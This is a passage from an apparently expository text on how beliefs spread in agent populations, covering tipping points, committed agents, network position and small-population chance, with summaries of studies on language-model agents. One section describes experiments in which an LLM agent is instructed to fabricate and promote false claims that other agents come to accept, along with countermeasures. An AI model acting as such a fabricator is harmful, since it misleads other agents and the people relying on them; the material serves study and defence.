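The mostly true outcome vanishes at z ≈ 0.24. The tipping point is a much earlier warning of this than the true share. When a fifth of the population is committed to the false answer, the tipping point has already risen from 0.372 to 0.630, but 91 per cent of the ordinary agents still give the true answer.

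The collapse is also slow to begin. If committed false agents make up 25 per cent of a population that had settled at its mostly true outcome, 78 per cent of the ordinary agents still hold the true answer after eight rounds. The true majority disappears in round 16, and by round 20 the true share is below 5 per cent. Someone who watched only the first eight rounds could easily conclude that the population was settling at a slightly lower true share.

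### Removing the source

If the committed agents leave after the collapse, the original map applies again, with its tipping point at 0.372. The true share is now 0.036, so the population settles at 0.040 and stays mostly false. Removing only some of the committed agents doesn't help either, because the mostly false outcome exists for every value of z in the table.

As with the temporary document near the fold, whether the population recovers depends on when the committed agents leave. With 25 per cent committed agents, it recovers if they leave after round 16, when the true share among ordinary agents is 0.48, but not if they leave after round 17, when the share is 0.35.

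After that, the population recovers only if the true share rises above 0.372. Correcting 35 per cent of the false agents simultaneously would be just enough. Another way is to add committed true agents, which raise the field by c times their fraction of the population. Once they exceed about 8 per cent, the mostly false outcome disappears and the true share starts to rise. They can leave once the true share among the ordinary agents has passed 0.372.

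None of this is necessary if the original map's only fixed point is mostly true, because the population starts to recover as soon as the committed agents are gone. False content that persists after its source is gone therefore suggests a second stable outcome, but the experimenter first has to make sure that the source is really gone.

### Fabricated claims that outlasted the fabricator

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* with groups of six language-model agents. They instructed one agent, the fabricator, to promote a false claim and gave the other five no instruction to favour it. Each of the 540 claims placed something invented in a larger category, such as a nonexistent singer in a real pop group, and they ranged from highly plausible to impossible.

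In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbours' latest messages, and chose to accept the claim, reject it or remain uncertain. It then updated a private memory. The fabricator published a supporting article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

When Yu and colleagues asked ten models about the claims directly, the models accepted between 0 and 9 per cent of them. By the tenth round, the honest agents' acceptance rate was between 34 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and the network. The network was either fully connected, a branching tree, or two communities, and for most models its shape changed the rate by only a few percentage points. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. Its rate was 47 per cent in the fully connected network and 34 per cent in the two communities.

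To test persistence with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues withdrew the fabricator halfway through and left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. At every level of plausibility, final acceptance was within one percentage point of what it had been at the withdrawal. When the fabricator stayed active, final acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher.

This looks like a population stuck at a mostly false outcome, but the articles offer a simpler explanation. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with different combinations of conversation, memory and web search:

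| What the agents could use | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 6.6% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Conversation and memory | 29.8% |
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Agents that could only search the web accepted as many claims as agents that could also talk and remember. The articles therefore acted as a permanent source that remained after the fabricator had gone. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents never published anything, so the fabricator's own articles were enough. A test for a second stable outcome would have to remove the articles as well as the fabricator, then check whether conversation and memory kept agents accepting the claim.

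In groups of ten, raising the number of fabricators from one to five increased acceptance among the honest agents only from 83 to 89 per cent. The increase would probably have been larger if the fabricators had worked mainly through their messages. Acceptance varied widely between models. When a Qwen3-8B fabricator tried to convince agents running other models of a sample of 100 claims, acceptance was 94 per cent for Qwen3-32B, 31 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 10 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

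Yu and colleagues also compared several countermeasures using Qwen3-8B, for which acceptance was 84.4 per cent without a defence. Reminding agents from the start to think independently and judge the evidence reduced it to 79.7 per cent. Labelling the original web pages as official reduced it only to 83.4 per cent, perhaps because those pages did not mention the invented things. Correcting the specific claim worked better, even though the corrections came only after the fabricator had withdrawn. Adding refutation articles to the web reduced acceptance to 57.1 per cent, and sending a correction to every honest agent reduced it to 27.8 per cent.

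The direct correction may have done better because it reached everyone, while each agent's search returned only three articles, which could be false ones instead of refutations. The figures count only acceptance, so some agents that stopped accepting a claim may have become uncertain instead of rejecting it. It is also unclear whether the correction changed the map or only the true share. An experimenter could test this by withdrawing the correction too and checking whether acceptance rises again.

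### How many committed agents it takes

The committed fraction needed to overturn an established answer, often called the *critical mass*, depends on which answer is established. The next table gives it for the logistic map with a coupling of 4.

| Field (h) | Committed false agents needed to overturn a mostly true outcome | Committed true agents needed to overturn a mostly false outcome |
|---|---|---|
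| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 1% |

Language models show even larger differences. In experiments on critical mass, agents usually play a naming game, in which pairs earn points by choosing the same name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let groups settle on one of two names and then added committed agents who always used the other. The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) for Llama-3-70B to 67 per cent for Llama-2-70b. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

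In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the critical mass for each pair of names in large populations. With a DeepSeek model, the critical mass for one pair was 3 per cent in one direction and more than 63 per cent in the other. For another pair the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. A single critical mass for a model would therefore be a poor guide to any particular pair of answers.

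The best-known threshold for people, 25 per cent, comes from a 2018 experiment by Centola and colleagues, which *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes. The researchers divided 194 participants into ten groups, which played an online naming game. Once a group had settled on a name, computer-controlled players making up between 15 and 35 per cent of the group began to promote another. When these players made up less than 25 per cent of a group, very few participants switched. At 25 per cent or more, uptake of the new name was 72 per cent. A theoretical model matched to the experiment had also given a threshold of about 25 per cent, but ten groups are too few for the experiment to locate the threshold precisely. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20 to 30 per cent as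 the typical range in this research.

Flint Ashery and colleagues put the critical mass in theoretical models at 10 to 40 per cent. Observations outside the laboratory vary more, from 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership down to 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes. Memory explains part of the variation between models. In *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), the critical mass generally rises with the number of past interactions that agents remember, and is about 31 per cent for simulated agents that remember 25.

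Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that the critical mass of committed agents can be very small if people are reluctant to change their views. This may be because reluctance also slows the return of wavering agents to the old convention, while the committed agents never stop promoting the new one. The critical mass also depends, in a complicated way, on the size of the groups in which people interact. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, needed far fewer committed agents when those agents occupied the best-connected positions.

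These figures do not carry over directly to factual questions. Players in a naming game gain by matching their partner, and neither name is more correct. An agent answering a factual question may have no reason to match anyone, and its own knowledge adds a field that differs from claim to claim. The 25 per cent found for people happens to be close to the 24 per cent in the logistic example, but a field of 1.0 instead of 0.5 would have given 32 per cent.

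The measured critical mass also depends on how long the experiment runs. For most of their models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if this happened within 30 rounds. In the logistic example with a field of 0.5, checking for a lost majority after eight rounds would give a critical mass of about 27 per cent instead of 24, because smaller committed groups need more time to overturn the majority.

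## Taking account of who hears whom

Under the map F, every message comes from a random member of the population. In most networks some agents have many listeners and others only a few, so two populations with the same true share can send out very different mixes of messages.

### What copiers on a network conserve

An agent's *degree*, written k, is its number of connections, and a *hub* is an agent with many more connections than is typical. Suppose connections work in both directions, and at each step a random agent copies a random neighbour. Let s be 1 for an agent that holds the true answer and 0 for one that holds the false answer. Agent i acts with probability 1/N and picks each neighbour with probability 1/k_i, so the expected change in s_i is

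(1/N) · sum over neighbours j of (s_j − s_i)/k_i

Adding these changes over all agents does not generally give zero, because the two ends of a connection have different degrees. Multiplying each agent's change by its degree removes the division. Every connection then appears twice in the sum, once as s_j − s_i and once as s_i − s_j, and the two cancel. The *degree-weighted share*

ω = (sum of k_i·s_i)/(sum of k_i)

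therefore stays constant on average. Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, found that copying conserves this quantity and not the plain true share. It is also the y of Jain and colleagues' theorem, the probability that an answer heard over a random connection is true.

A finite, connected population of copiers eventually becomes unanimous, with ω at 1 or 0. The average of ω never changes, so the chance that everyone ends up holding the true answer, called its *fixation probability*, equals the starting ω.

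In a star network with 100 leaves, each leaf connects only to the hub. The hub has degree 100 and each leaf has degree 1, so the degrees add up to 200. If only the hub starts with the true answer, the population settles on it with probability 100/200 = 0.5. If only one leaf does, the probability is 1/200 = 0.005. In both cases, 1 of the 101 agents starts with the true answer.

When the hub is right, the true share soon rises. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) derives rate equations for this type of network, which give an expected true share among the leaves of 43 per cent after one unit of time, in which each agent acts once on average.

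Less extreme networks have the same property. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents are hubs with 40 connections each and the other 900 have 4 each. The hubs then have 4,000 of the 7,600 connection ends. If all the hubs and no other agents start with the true answer, the population settles on it with probability 0.53, even though nine in ten agents start out wrong.

### Reversing who starts the exchange

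Now suppose that a random agent sends its answer to a random neighbour, who adopts it. Agent i's expected change becomes the sum of (s_j − s_i)/k_j over its neighbours j, because the sender now chooses among its own k_j neighbours. Dividing by k_i makes the contributions from the two ends of each connection cancel again, so each agent has a weight of 1/k instead of k. In a third version, a connection is picked at random, and one of its two agents, also picked at random, copies the other. All agents then have equal weight.

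| Order of events | Weight | Lone true hub on the star | Lone true leaf on the star | 100 true hubs among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent copies a neighbour | k | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| Random connection, random direction | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| Random agent overwrites a neighbour | 1/k | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

*Generalized voter-like models on heterogeneous networks* (2012) explains the reversal. When agents look for an answer to copy, they find hubs more often. When agents push their answers onto others, they reach hubs more often, so a hub's answer rarely lasts. In simulations with 1,000 agents, *Voter models on weighted networks* (2010) confirmed that a lone opinion does best starting from a high-degree agent when agents copy, and from a low-degree agent when they push. Sood and colleagues extended the result to the case where one answer has a slight advantage.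 A lone agent's chance of converting everyone is still proportional to its degree k when agents copy and to 1/k when they push.

A forecaster therefore needs to know the schedule as well as the network diagram. The first order best matches agents that each read their inbox once per round, as in El and colleagues' communities. The last order is a better match when an agent that finishes a task messages one other agent, which then revises its own answer.

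### One-way connections

Agents often read others who never read them. Counting listeners is then not enough, because the listeners may have no listeners of their own. Let P_ij be the probability that agent i copies agent j when i acts. A weighted share with weights π is conserved if

π_j = sum over i of π_i·P_ij

so each agent's weight is made up of what its listeners pass on to it. DeGroot averaging gives starting opinions the same weights. *Conservation laws for voter-like models on directed networks* (2009) derives the weights for networks in which every agent can eventually influence every other.

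Chains and trees lack this property if messages travel only outwards. The first agent in a chain, like the root of a tree, reads nobody, so its weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0. If the others only copy, they all end up with its answer, whatever they started with.

### Correct documents and stronger models

Jain and colleagues tested whether an agent's position in the network still matters when the agents are language models, which do more than copy. In their networks of 100 agents, each agent saw its sources' latest answers, its own previous answer and a private document. In each experiment, 35 agents received a correct document, and each of the others received a correct, incorrect, incomplete or empty one at random.

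The placement experiment used questions about 30 books from Project Gutenberg. The influential positions were at the beginning of the chain, near the root of the tree, and held by the agents with the most connections in a network with power-law degrees. In all three networks, putting correct documents in the influential positions raised the final true share, while putting them in the least influential positions made little difference. Jain and colleagues plot these gains as curves but do not give a table of their sizes.

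When documents were placed at random, the outcome varied more in the power-law network than in the chain or the tree. Degree weights would lead us to expect some extra variation in a network with hubs, since a few agents carry much of the weight and which documents they get depends on chance. The chain's lower variation is more surprising, because its first agent would determine the outcome if the agents only copied. The private documents probably prevented this by giving each agent its own evidence to weigh against the message it received.

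A second experiment mixed models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. More agents reached the truth when the larger models occupied the best-connected positions. This held for the book questions, for questions about recent news, and for facts that had changed since the models' training. Jain and colleagues also compared ways of generating the network and found that power-law networks spread correct answers best, while networks that connect pairs of agents purely at random did worse.

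### Committed agents on hubs

Passaro and colleagues studied position on a much larger scale, using the naming game. Their agents followed policies taken from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy lists how likely the model is to output each of two words, given each possible memory of its last five interactions. Looking up a policy takes much less compute than querying a model, so the populations could have up to 100,000 agents.

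The study used eleven word pairs, such as "young" and "old", and four networks. One network was fully connected, and in another every agent had exactly four random connections. The other two had power-law degree distributions, one with pronounced hubs and an average degree of 8.6, and one with nearly even degrees and an average of 4.8.

The next table gives the median critical mass for 10,000 agents, defined as the smallest committed fraction that succeeded in at least half of the runs. The last column follows from the networks' degree distributions.

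| Network | Position of committed agents | Share of agents | Share of connection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounced hubs | Hubs | 3% | 16% |
| Pronounced hubs | Random | 16% | 16% |
| Pronounced hubs | Low degree | 35% | 17% |
| Nearly even | Hubs | 6% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 13% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Low degree | 15% | 13% |

Within each network, the three critical masses are almost the same when we count connections instead of agents. In these runs, a random connection became active and both of its agents played, so ordinary agents met a committed agent in proportion to its number of connections. Under plain copying, an ordinary hub gains no influence from being heard more often, because it also changes its own answer more often by the same factor. A committed hub does gain influence, since it never changes its answer. We compared medians over four models, eleven pairs and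 both directions, so the match may not hold for a particular pair.

A critical mass measured in a fully connected population can be too high or too low for a sparse one. With Phi-4 and random placement, overturning the population's preferred word took 29 per cent of agents in the fully connected network but only 13 per cent when each agent had four connections. With Llama, it took 24 per cent in the fully connected network and 31 per cent in the sparse one.

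When all the agents were ordinary and started with empty memories, the network rarely affected which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, 40 had the same usual winner under every condition. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In the fully connected network, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more agents. When each agent had four connections, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. "Tall" nearly always beat "short" in the fully connected network and usually lost to it in the two sparsest networks.

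The network did affect how quickly the agents reached consensus. With QwQ-32B and four connections per agent, consensus took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as in the fully connected network, depending on the word pair. With sixteen connections, it took at most 1.8 times as long.

These words are conventions, so none of them is the true answer. The results show how position affects the spread of an answer, but they can't show whether a network favours the truth.

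### Populations in which connectivity explained nothing

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* appears to contradict all this. Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, and in each round every agent heard one random neighbour's confidence in a claim. The 1,620 runs per model covered 27 networks from three families, three starting averages, four claims and committed fractions from 0 to 10 per cent.

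For all eight models, the network's average degree and *algebraic connectivity*, which sets the speed of agreement in classical averaging, together explained no variation in the final average beyond what other factors explained. The starting average and the committed fraction explained up to 23 per cent, depending on the model. Similarly, in groups of twelve real agents, changing the network moved the agents' final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

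Committed agents, whose confidence in the claim was fixed at 95 per cent, moved the final average by at most 0.15 even when they made up a tenth of the population. Dhayalkar concludes that they fragment a population instead of winning it over. With Mistral-7B, for example, 91 per cent of runs reached consensus when there were no committed agents, but only 10 per cent did when a tenth of the agents were committed.

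Some of this fragmentation may come from the definition of consensus, which is a standard deviation below 0.12. If every ordinary agent settles at 0.40 while a tenth of the population stays at 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.165, so the run doesn't count as a consensus even though all the ordinary agents agree. The definition probably doesn't explain all of the fragmentation, because with Llama-3.1-8B, consensus fell from 100 per cent of runs to none, and those runs included a true claim, on which ordinary agents should already have been close to the committed ones.

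### When position can change the outcome

The conflict may arise because Dhayalkar's populations have one stable outcome and Passaro and colleagues' have two. Suppose each agent applies the same map F to the true share among its own sources, and F never falls as that share rises. After n rounds, every agent's probability of being true lies between the results of applying F n times to 0 and n times to 1. If F has only one fixed point, both bounds approach it as n grows, so the network can affect only how fast the agents reach it.

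If there are two stable outcomes, the network can determine which one the population reaches. The population with 100 hubs and 900 other agents is an example. The table gives its final true share under the logistic map, assuming that each inbox contains the expected mix of answers. In the first two rows, 100 agents start with the true answer and the rest with the false one. In the last row, 100 agents have a permanent document that raises their field by 2.

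| What the 100 agents have | Field (h) and coupling (c) | If they are hubs | If they are not hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True starting answer, one stable outcome | 1.2 and 4 | 99% | 99% |
| True starting answer, two stable outcomes | 0.5 and 4 | 99% | 4% |
| Permanent document, one stable outcome | −1 and 1.5 | 33% | 14% |

In the second row, the population settles on the true answer only if the degree-weighted share of agents starting with it exceeds the tipping point of 0.372. A hundred hubs starting with the true answer bring that share to 0.53, which is enough. If 400 of the other agents started with it instead, the share would be only 0.21, and the population would settle on the false answer although 40 per cent of its agents started with the true one.

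The last row resembles Jain and colleagues' experiments, in which the documents stayed in the prompts. It has only one stable outcome, which depends on which agents have the documents and not on the starting answers. Without any documents, the true share would be 10 per cent.

So the number of stable outcomes explains only part of the conflict. This explanation fits some of Dhayalkar's models well. With the two smallest, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, populations that started at an average of 0.3 ended at the same average as those that started at 0.7. With four others, between 17 and 49 per cent of the difference in starting averages remained at the end. Thirty rounds may have been too few for the effect of the starting average to disappear, or these populations may have had a second stable outcome.

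Dhayalkar's design is the other part of the explanation. All agents in a simulation followed the same measured responses, and Dhayalkar varied how many were committed but did not test whether it mattered which ones. If hubs and other agents start with the same mix of beliefs, a belief's degree-weighted share is close to its unweighted share, and connectivity should explain little even with two stable outcomes. In Passaro and colleagues' populations, this was the case for the 40 word pairs that had the same winner on every network. The two studies therefore largely agree where they overlap, and Dhayalkar's result is no reason to ignore the positions of committed agents or documents.

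Even among identical agents, the network can matter in two further ways. First, it can determine how many messages an agent reads at once, and Fukushima's measurements showed that this number changes the update rule. Dhayalkar's agents always read one message at a time, so the effect could not occur there.

The other way is through lasting neighbours. With Llama's policy for "young" and "old", fully connected populations of 1,000 or more agents never reached consensus, while populations in which each agent had four connections always did. When Passaro and colleagues kept each agent's number of connections but reshuffled who was connected to whom before every interaction, the populations again failed to reach consensus. Agents with few, permanent partners can agree locally first, and no map based on the population's overall share can represent this. A forecaster whose agents have only a few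 fixed sources should therefore simulate the measured update rule on the actual network.

### Like-minded neighbours

*Homophily* is the tendency of agents to connect with others like themselves. If agents with the same answer mostly hear each other, the population may behave like two separate populations.

For copiers, the separation is temporary. Sood and colleagues simulated two groups of 10,000 agents that started with opposite answers. When every agent had 100 connections to the other group, the share holding a given answer converged across the two groups after about 100 units of time, and the groups then drifted to unanimity together. With only one such connection per agent, the two shares drifted almost independently.

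The separation can be permanent when there are two stable outcomes. Suppose two equally large groups follow the logistic map with c = 4 and h = 0.5, one mostly true and the other mostly false. If 8 per cent of each agent's messages come from the other group, both groups stay as they are. At 9 per cent, the mostly false group loses its stable point and becomes mostly true. With h = 1.2 there is only one stable outcome, and both groups reach it however rarely they communicate.

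Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied homophily in networks of 100 agents. The agents debated in pairs whether the ship of Theseus, whose parts have all been replaced, is still the same ship. Each agent started at one end of a seven-point opinion scale.

When half the Llama 3.2 3B agents started on each side, most moved towards agreeing that it is the same ship, within about 20 rounds when homophily was low and more slowly when it was higher. With complete homophily, several opinions still coexisted after 100 rounds. Populations of Gemma 3 4B kept their initial split almost unchanged at every level of homophily, because the agents hardly responded to one another.

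Gemma's behaviour changed when each agent also saw how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. When 10 per cent of agents started out agreeing, that minority grew substantially if agents were connected only to those with the opposite opinion. At every higher level of homophily that Cau and colleagues tested, the opposing majority stayed dominant. A tipping point would produce this pattern, since mixing exposes the majority to many more minority messages. But the evidence for one is weak, because all ten runs at each level used the same network, and a slow drift could also look stable for 100 rounds. The question also has no agreed answer, so the movement towards "the same ship" can't show whether agents tend to settle on true content.

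### Specialists among the agents

Specialists, like hubs, could have unusual influence. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) tested them in networks of 48 agents. The agents judged 20 true or false statements about what drugs treat, such as that terbutaline is indicated for asthma. They could call each one correct, incorrect or neither. In ten rounds, each agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with those neighbours' stated professions.

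Giving identical general-purpose models different professions in their prompts made them change their beliefs more often, but they mostly switched back and forth between beliefs. The professions had no statistically significant effect on consensus, the share of agents holding the most common belief, but most of these populations started out unanimous, so consensus had little room to rise.

Replacing some of the agents with models trained further on medicine, chemistry, mathematics and other fields had a much larger effect. Consensus then started lower, at about 70 per cent, and rose by 17 to 19 percentage points during a run. Matching a specialist's stated profession to its training made no detectable difference. The type of network changed the size of some effects but never their direction.

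Some specialists consistently influenced their neighbours more than others did, but the differences were small, with the speaker's identity accounting for 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in influence. The other agents may therefore not have deferred much to expertise. Much of the rise in consensus could have occurred just because models with different training start out disagreeing.

Savcisens and colleagues also fitted simple rules to the runs and compared their forecasts. The rule that best reproduced the course of consensus used an agent's current belief and the distribution of beliefs in the whole population, and it scored about 92 per cent in the populations with specialists. Using the beliefs of the agent's neighbours instead lowered the score by one to three points. However, an agent's model, its stated profession and its neighbours' beliefs helped to predict what that agent would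 believe in the final round.

In a network without pronounced hubs, a forecaster may be able to predict how far the agents will agree without knowing who hears whom. The forecast would not show whether they will agree on the truth, because the consensus measure gives full marks to unanimous agreement even when the agents are wrong. Scoring the same runs against the known status of each drug would show whether the medical specialists moved the others towards correct answers.

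## Allowing for small populations and short runs

The mean-field map gives the expected true share, which large populations follow closely. Smaller populations stray from it because a few early switches can decide which answer wins. Many runs also stop long before the population reaches a fixed point. El and colleagues, for example, ran communities of 32 agents for eight rounds.

### The chance that copying ends in the truth

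Suppose N agents only copy one another and everyone can read everyone else's messages. True messages convert a fraction p of the opponents who read them, and false messages convert a fraction q. When i agents hold the true answer, i rises by one at a rate of p·i(N − i)/N and falls by one at a rate of q·i(N − i)/N. The ratio of these rates is r = p/q for every i, so the next change raises i by one with probability r/(1 + r) and lowers it by one with probability 1/(1 + r).

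Let P_i be the fixation probability of the true answer when i agents hold it. Averaging over the next change gives

P_i = (r·P_{i+1} + P_{i−1})/(1 + r)

which rearranges to P_{i+1} − P_i = (P_i − P_{i−1})/r. Each extra true agent therefore raises the probability by 1/r times as much as the one before. Since P_0 = 0 and P_N = 1, adding up this geometric series gives

P_i = (1 − r^−i)/(1 − r^−N)

If r = 1, all the increments are equal and P_i = i/N. The table gives the fixation probability of the true answer among a hundred agents.

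| True agents at the start | Equal persuasiveness | True messages 5% more persuasive (r = 1.05) | False messages 5% more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.61 |

In the earlier example with p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, the rate equation predicted that one true agent in a hundred would convert nearly everyone. The formula gives that agent a fixation probability of 0.25, so the true answer dies out in the other three quarters of runs.

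In a large population, r^−N is close to zero, so the fixation probability depends on the number of true agents and hardly at all on their share of the population. With r = 1.05, 62 true agents have a 95 per cent chance of converting everyone else, whether the population has a thousand members or a million.

### Permanent unanimity and temporary stability

Agents that only copy can never leave unanimity, but a long enough run of chance events can move a population away from a stable mixed share. In the earlier example of agents that slip but never correct themselves, which had a stable true share of 0.9, every finite population eventually becomes all false. With p = 0.4, q = 0.3 and d = 0.01, twenty agents take about 1,900 units of time on average to do so. A hundred agents take about two billion, so a forecaster can treat 0.9 as permanent for the larger group.

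*Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) describes a similar case. Its rate equations predict that all the opinions coexist indefinitely, but a large finite population stays near that mixture only for a time before everyone becomes a centrist.

When agents can switch spontaneously in both directions, the share keeps fluctuating around its fixed point. For agents that follow the logistic map and answer one at a time, the standard deviation is roughly

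√(x(1 − x)/(N(1 − slope)))

where the slope is that of the map at the fixed point. With h = 0 and c = 1.5, the fixed point is 0.5 and the slope is 0.75. The true share of a hundred agents then has a standard deviation of 0.10, twice what it would be if they ignored one another. Finding 40 true agents at one moment would be no reason to doubt the forecast of 50.

### Starting near a tipping point

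With two stable points, chance matters most for populations that start near the tipping point. In the logistic example with c = 4 and h = 0.5, the tipping point is 0.372. The table gives the chance of reaching the mostly true outcome when agents answer one at a time.

| Agents | Start at 0.35 | Start at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 62% |
| 100 | 35% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 96% |
| Infinitely many | 0% | 100% |

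The uncertain zone around the tipping point narrows as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. In this example, a start more than about 1/√N away from the tipping point leads to the predicted outcome in roughly 98 per cent of runs. That distance is 0.10 for a hundred agents and 0.03 for a thousand. Chance matters somewhat less when all agents answer at once, because random timing no longer adds noise. A hundred agents starting at 0.40 would then reach the mostly true outcome more than 80 per cent of the time.

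*N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics* (2024) shows the same narrowing in simulations of 200 to 3,200 individuals, with 100,000 runs per estimate. The average time to unanimity grew roughly as the logarithm of the population size.

Language models can also reach opposite outcomes from the same start. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes simulations of fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B on a question about gender, with 25 runs from each of seven starting shares. From an even split, the agents always moved to the model's preferred side. When only 10 per cent started on that side, almost every run ended against it. When 30 per cent did, some runs ended nearly unanimous for it and others nearly unanimous against it, so a single run from that share would have been of very little use for forecasting.

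### How long a population stays on one side

A population can also cross the tipping point after it has settled. In the logistic example, a hundred agents at the mostly false outcome need about 33 net switches to reach the tipping point, and at every step a switch back is more likely than a switch toward it. The chance of crossing is roughly the product of the odds at each step. Doubling the population doubles the number of steps, which roughly squares this already small chance. The average waiting time therefore grows exponentially with N.

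Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, review methods for calculating such waiting times. When a population switches between two stable points, the average wait is approximately a constant times e^(N·ΔS), where the constant does not depend on N. If agents switch one at a time, ΔS is the integral of ln(loss rate/gain rate) from the stable point up to the tipping point. For the logistic map, the integrand is

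ln(x/(1 − x)) − h − c(2x − 1)

The integral is 0.123 for leaving the mostly false outcome. For leaving the mostly true outcome, the gain and loss rates swap and the integral is 0.600. The table gives the resulting waits in units of time in which each agent answers once on average.

| Agents | Leaving the mostly false outcome | Leaving the mostly true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 5 million |
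| 50 | nearly 10,000 | more than 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 4 million | more than 10²⁷ |

Both outcomes are stable, but a population of twenty agents would leave the false one fairly soon and then stay at the true one almost indefinitely. A run of eight rounds would probably be too short for them to leave either.

A common shortcut is to add normally distributed noise to the rate equation. Assaf and Meerson warn that this can make the estimated waiting time wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with N. In their example of a population with births, deaths and competition, when the birth rate is twice the basic death rate, the shortcut gives an exponent of 0.151N instead of 0.153N. For N = 1,000, the shortcut underestimates the time to extinction by a factor of about 15.

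### Why change is slow near a fold

As a population approaches a fold, the stable point and the tipping point move together and the barrier between them shrinks. Assaf and Meerson show that close to the fold, ΔS is proportional to the cube of the distance between the two points, so halving the distance divides the exponent by eight. With c = 4, a hundred agents leave the mostly false outcome after about 4 million units of time when h = 0.5, but after about 40 when h = 1.0. A thousand agents take about 3,000 units when h = 1.0. The map has the same two stable points for both population sizes, so population size determines whether the mostly false one lasts.

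When the field h is just above its value at the fold, h_fold ≈ 1.066, the expected true share still moves slowly past the level where the mostly false outcome used to be. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/√(h − h_fold). Starting from a true share of 0.04, the population reaches a true majority in round 12 if h = 1.2, in round 26 if h = 1.1, and only after nearly 80 rounds if h = 1.070.

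With h = 1.1, the true share after eight rounds is 0.13 and rises by less than half a percentage point per round, so the population looks settled. A short run can therefore miss a fold, as Fukushima's eight-round test did. An error of 0.1 in the measured field can also lead us to confuse a change that takes 26 rounds with one that a large population may never make.

A run can also be too short for reasons unrelated to a fold. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had 150 agents try to agree on one of thousands of possible words. At the lowest sampler temperature, agents running phi3:14b had not agreed after 175,000 interactions, or more than 2,000 per agent. They often did not settle on a word they already knew, so their lists of possible words grew long. At the highest temperature, the average list shrank to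 about one word within roughly 10,000 interactions.

### Larger groups and collective bias

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (final version, August 2026) measures how the outcome of a naming game changes with the number of agents. As in Passaro and colleagues' simulations, agents remembered five interactions and followed policies taken from four models. Running the models directly gave similar results in the cases the researchers checked.

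An agent can have 1,365 different memories, so the mean-field equation needs a share for each one:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + sum over i and j of x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The equation usually settles at one of two fixed points, where every memory contains only one word. The researchers call the word that large populations choose *strong* and the other *weak*. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the strong word's fixed point is stable or both are. When both are stable, a large population with empty memories starts in the strong word's basin of attraction.

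Smaller populations sometimes settle on the weak word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the strong word, "African", won 59.9 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100 and effectively all with 1,000. The population size needed to make the outcome certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

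If agents copied each other with a bias towards the strong word, starting from an even split, the log-odds of the strong word would be proportional to N, and so ten times as large with 100 agents as with 10. In the GPT-4o runs, they were only about four times as large. A model in which the population starts at a fixed distance from a tipping point fits better. Noise shrinks as 1/√N, so that distance, measured in standard deviations, should be √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large with 100 agents. On a normal curve, the 72.0 per cent for 10 agents is 0.58 standard deviations above an even chance and the 98.1 per cent for 100 agents is 2.07, a ratio of 3.6. The stability calculations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* support this model, since both consensus points are stable for this word pair.

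A group can also reverse the preference of its members. A single Llama agent with an empty memory prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settle on "gay". In the smallest groups, the first few choices decide the outcome, so it reflects the initial preference. Larger groups take longer to agree, so the agents' responses to their memories have more influence. Testing one agent or a group of four would therefore give the wrong forecast for a group of a hundred.

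### The largest group that reaches consensus

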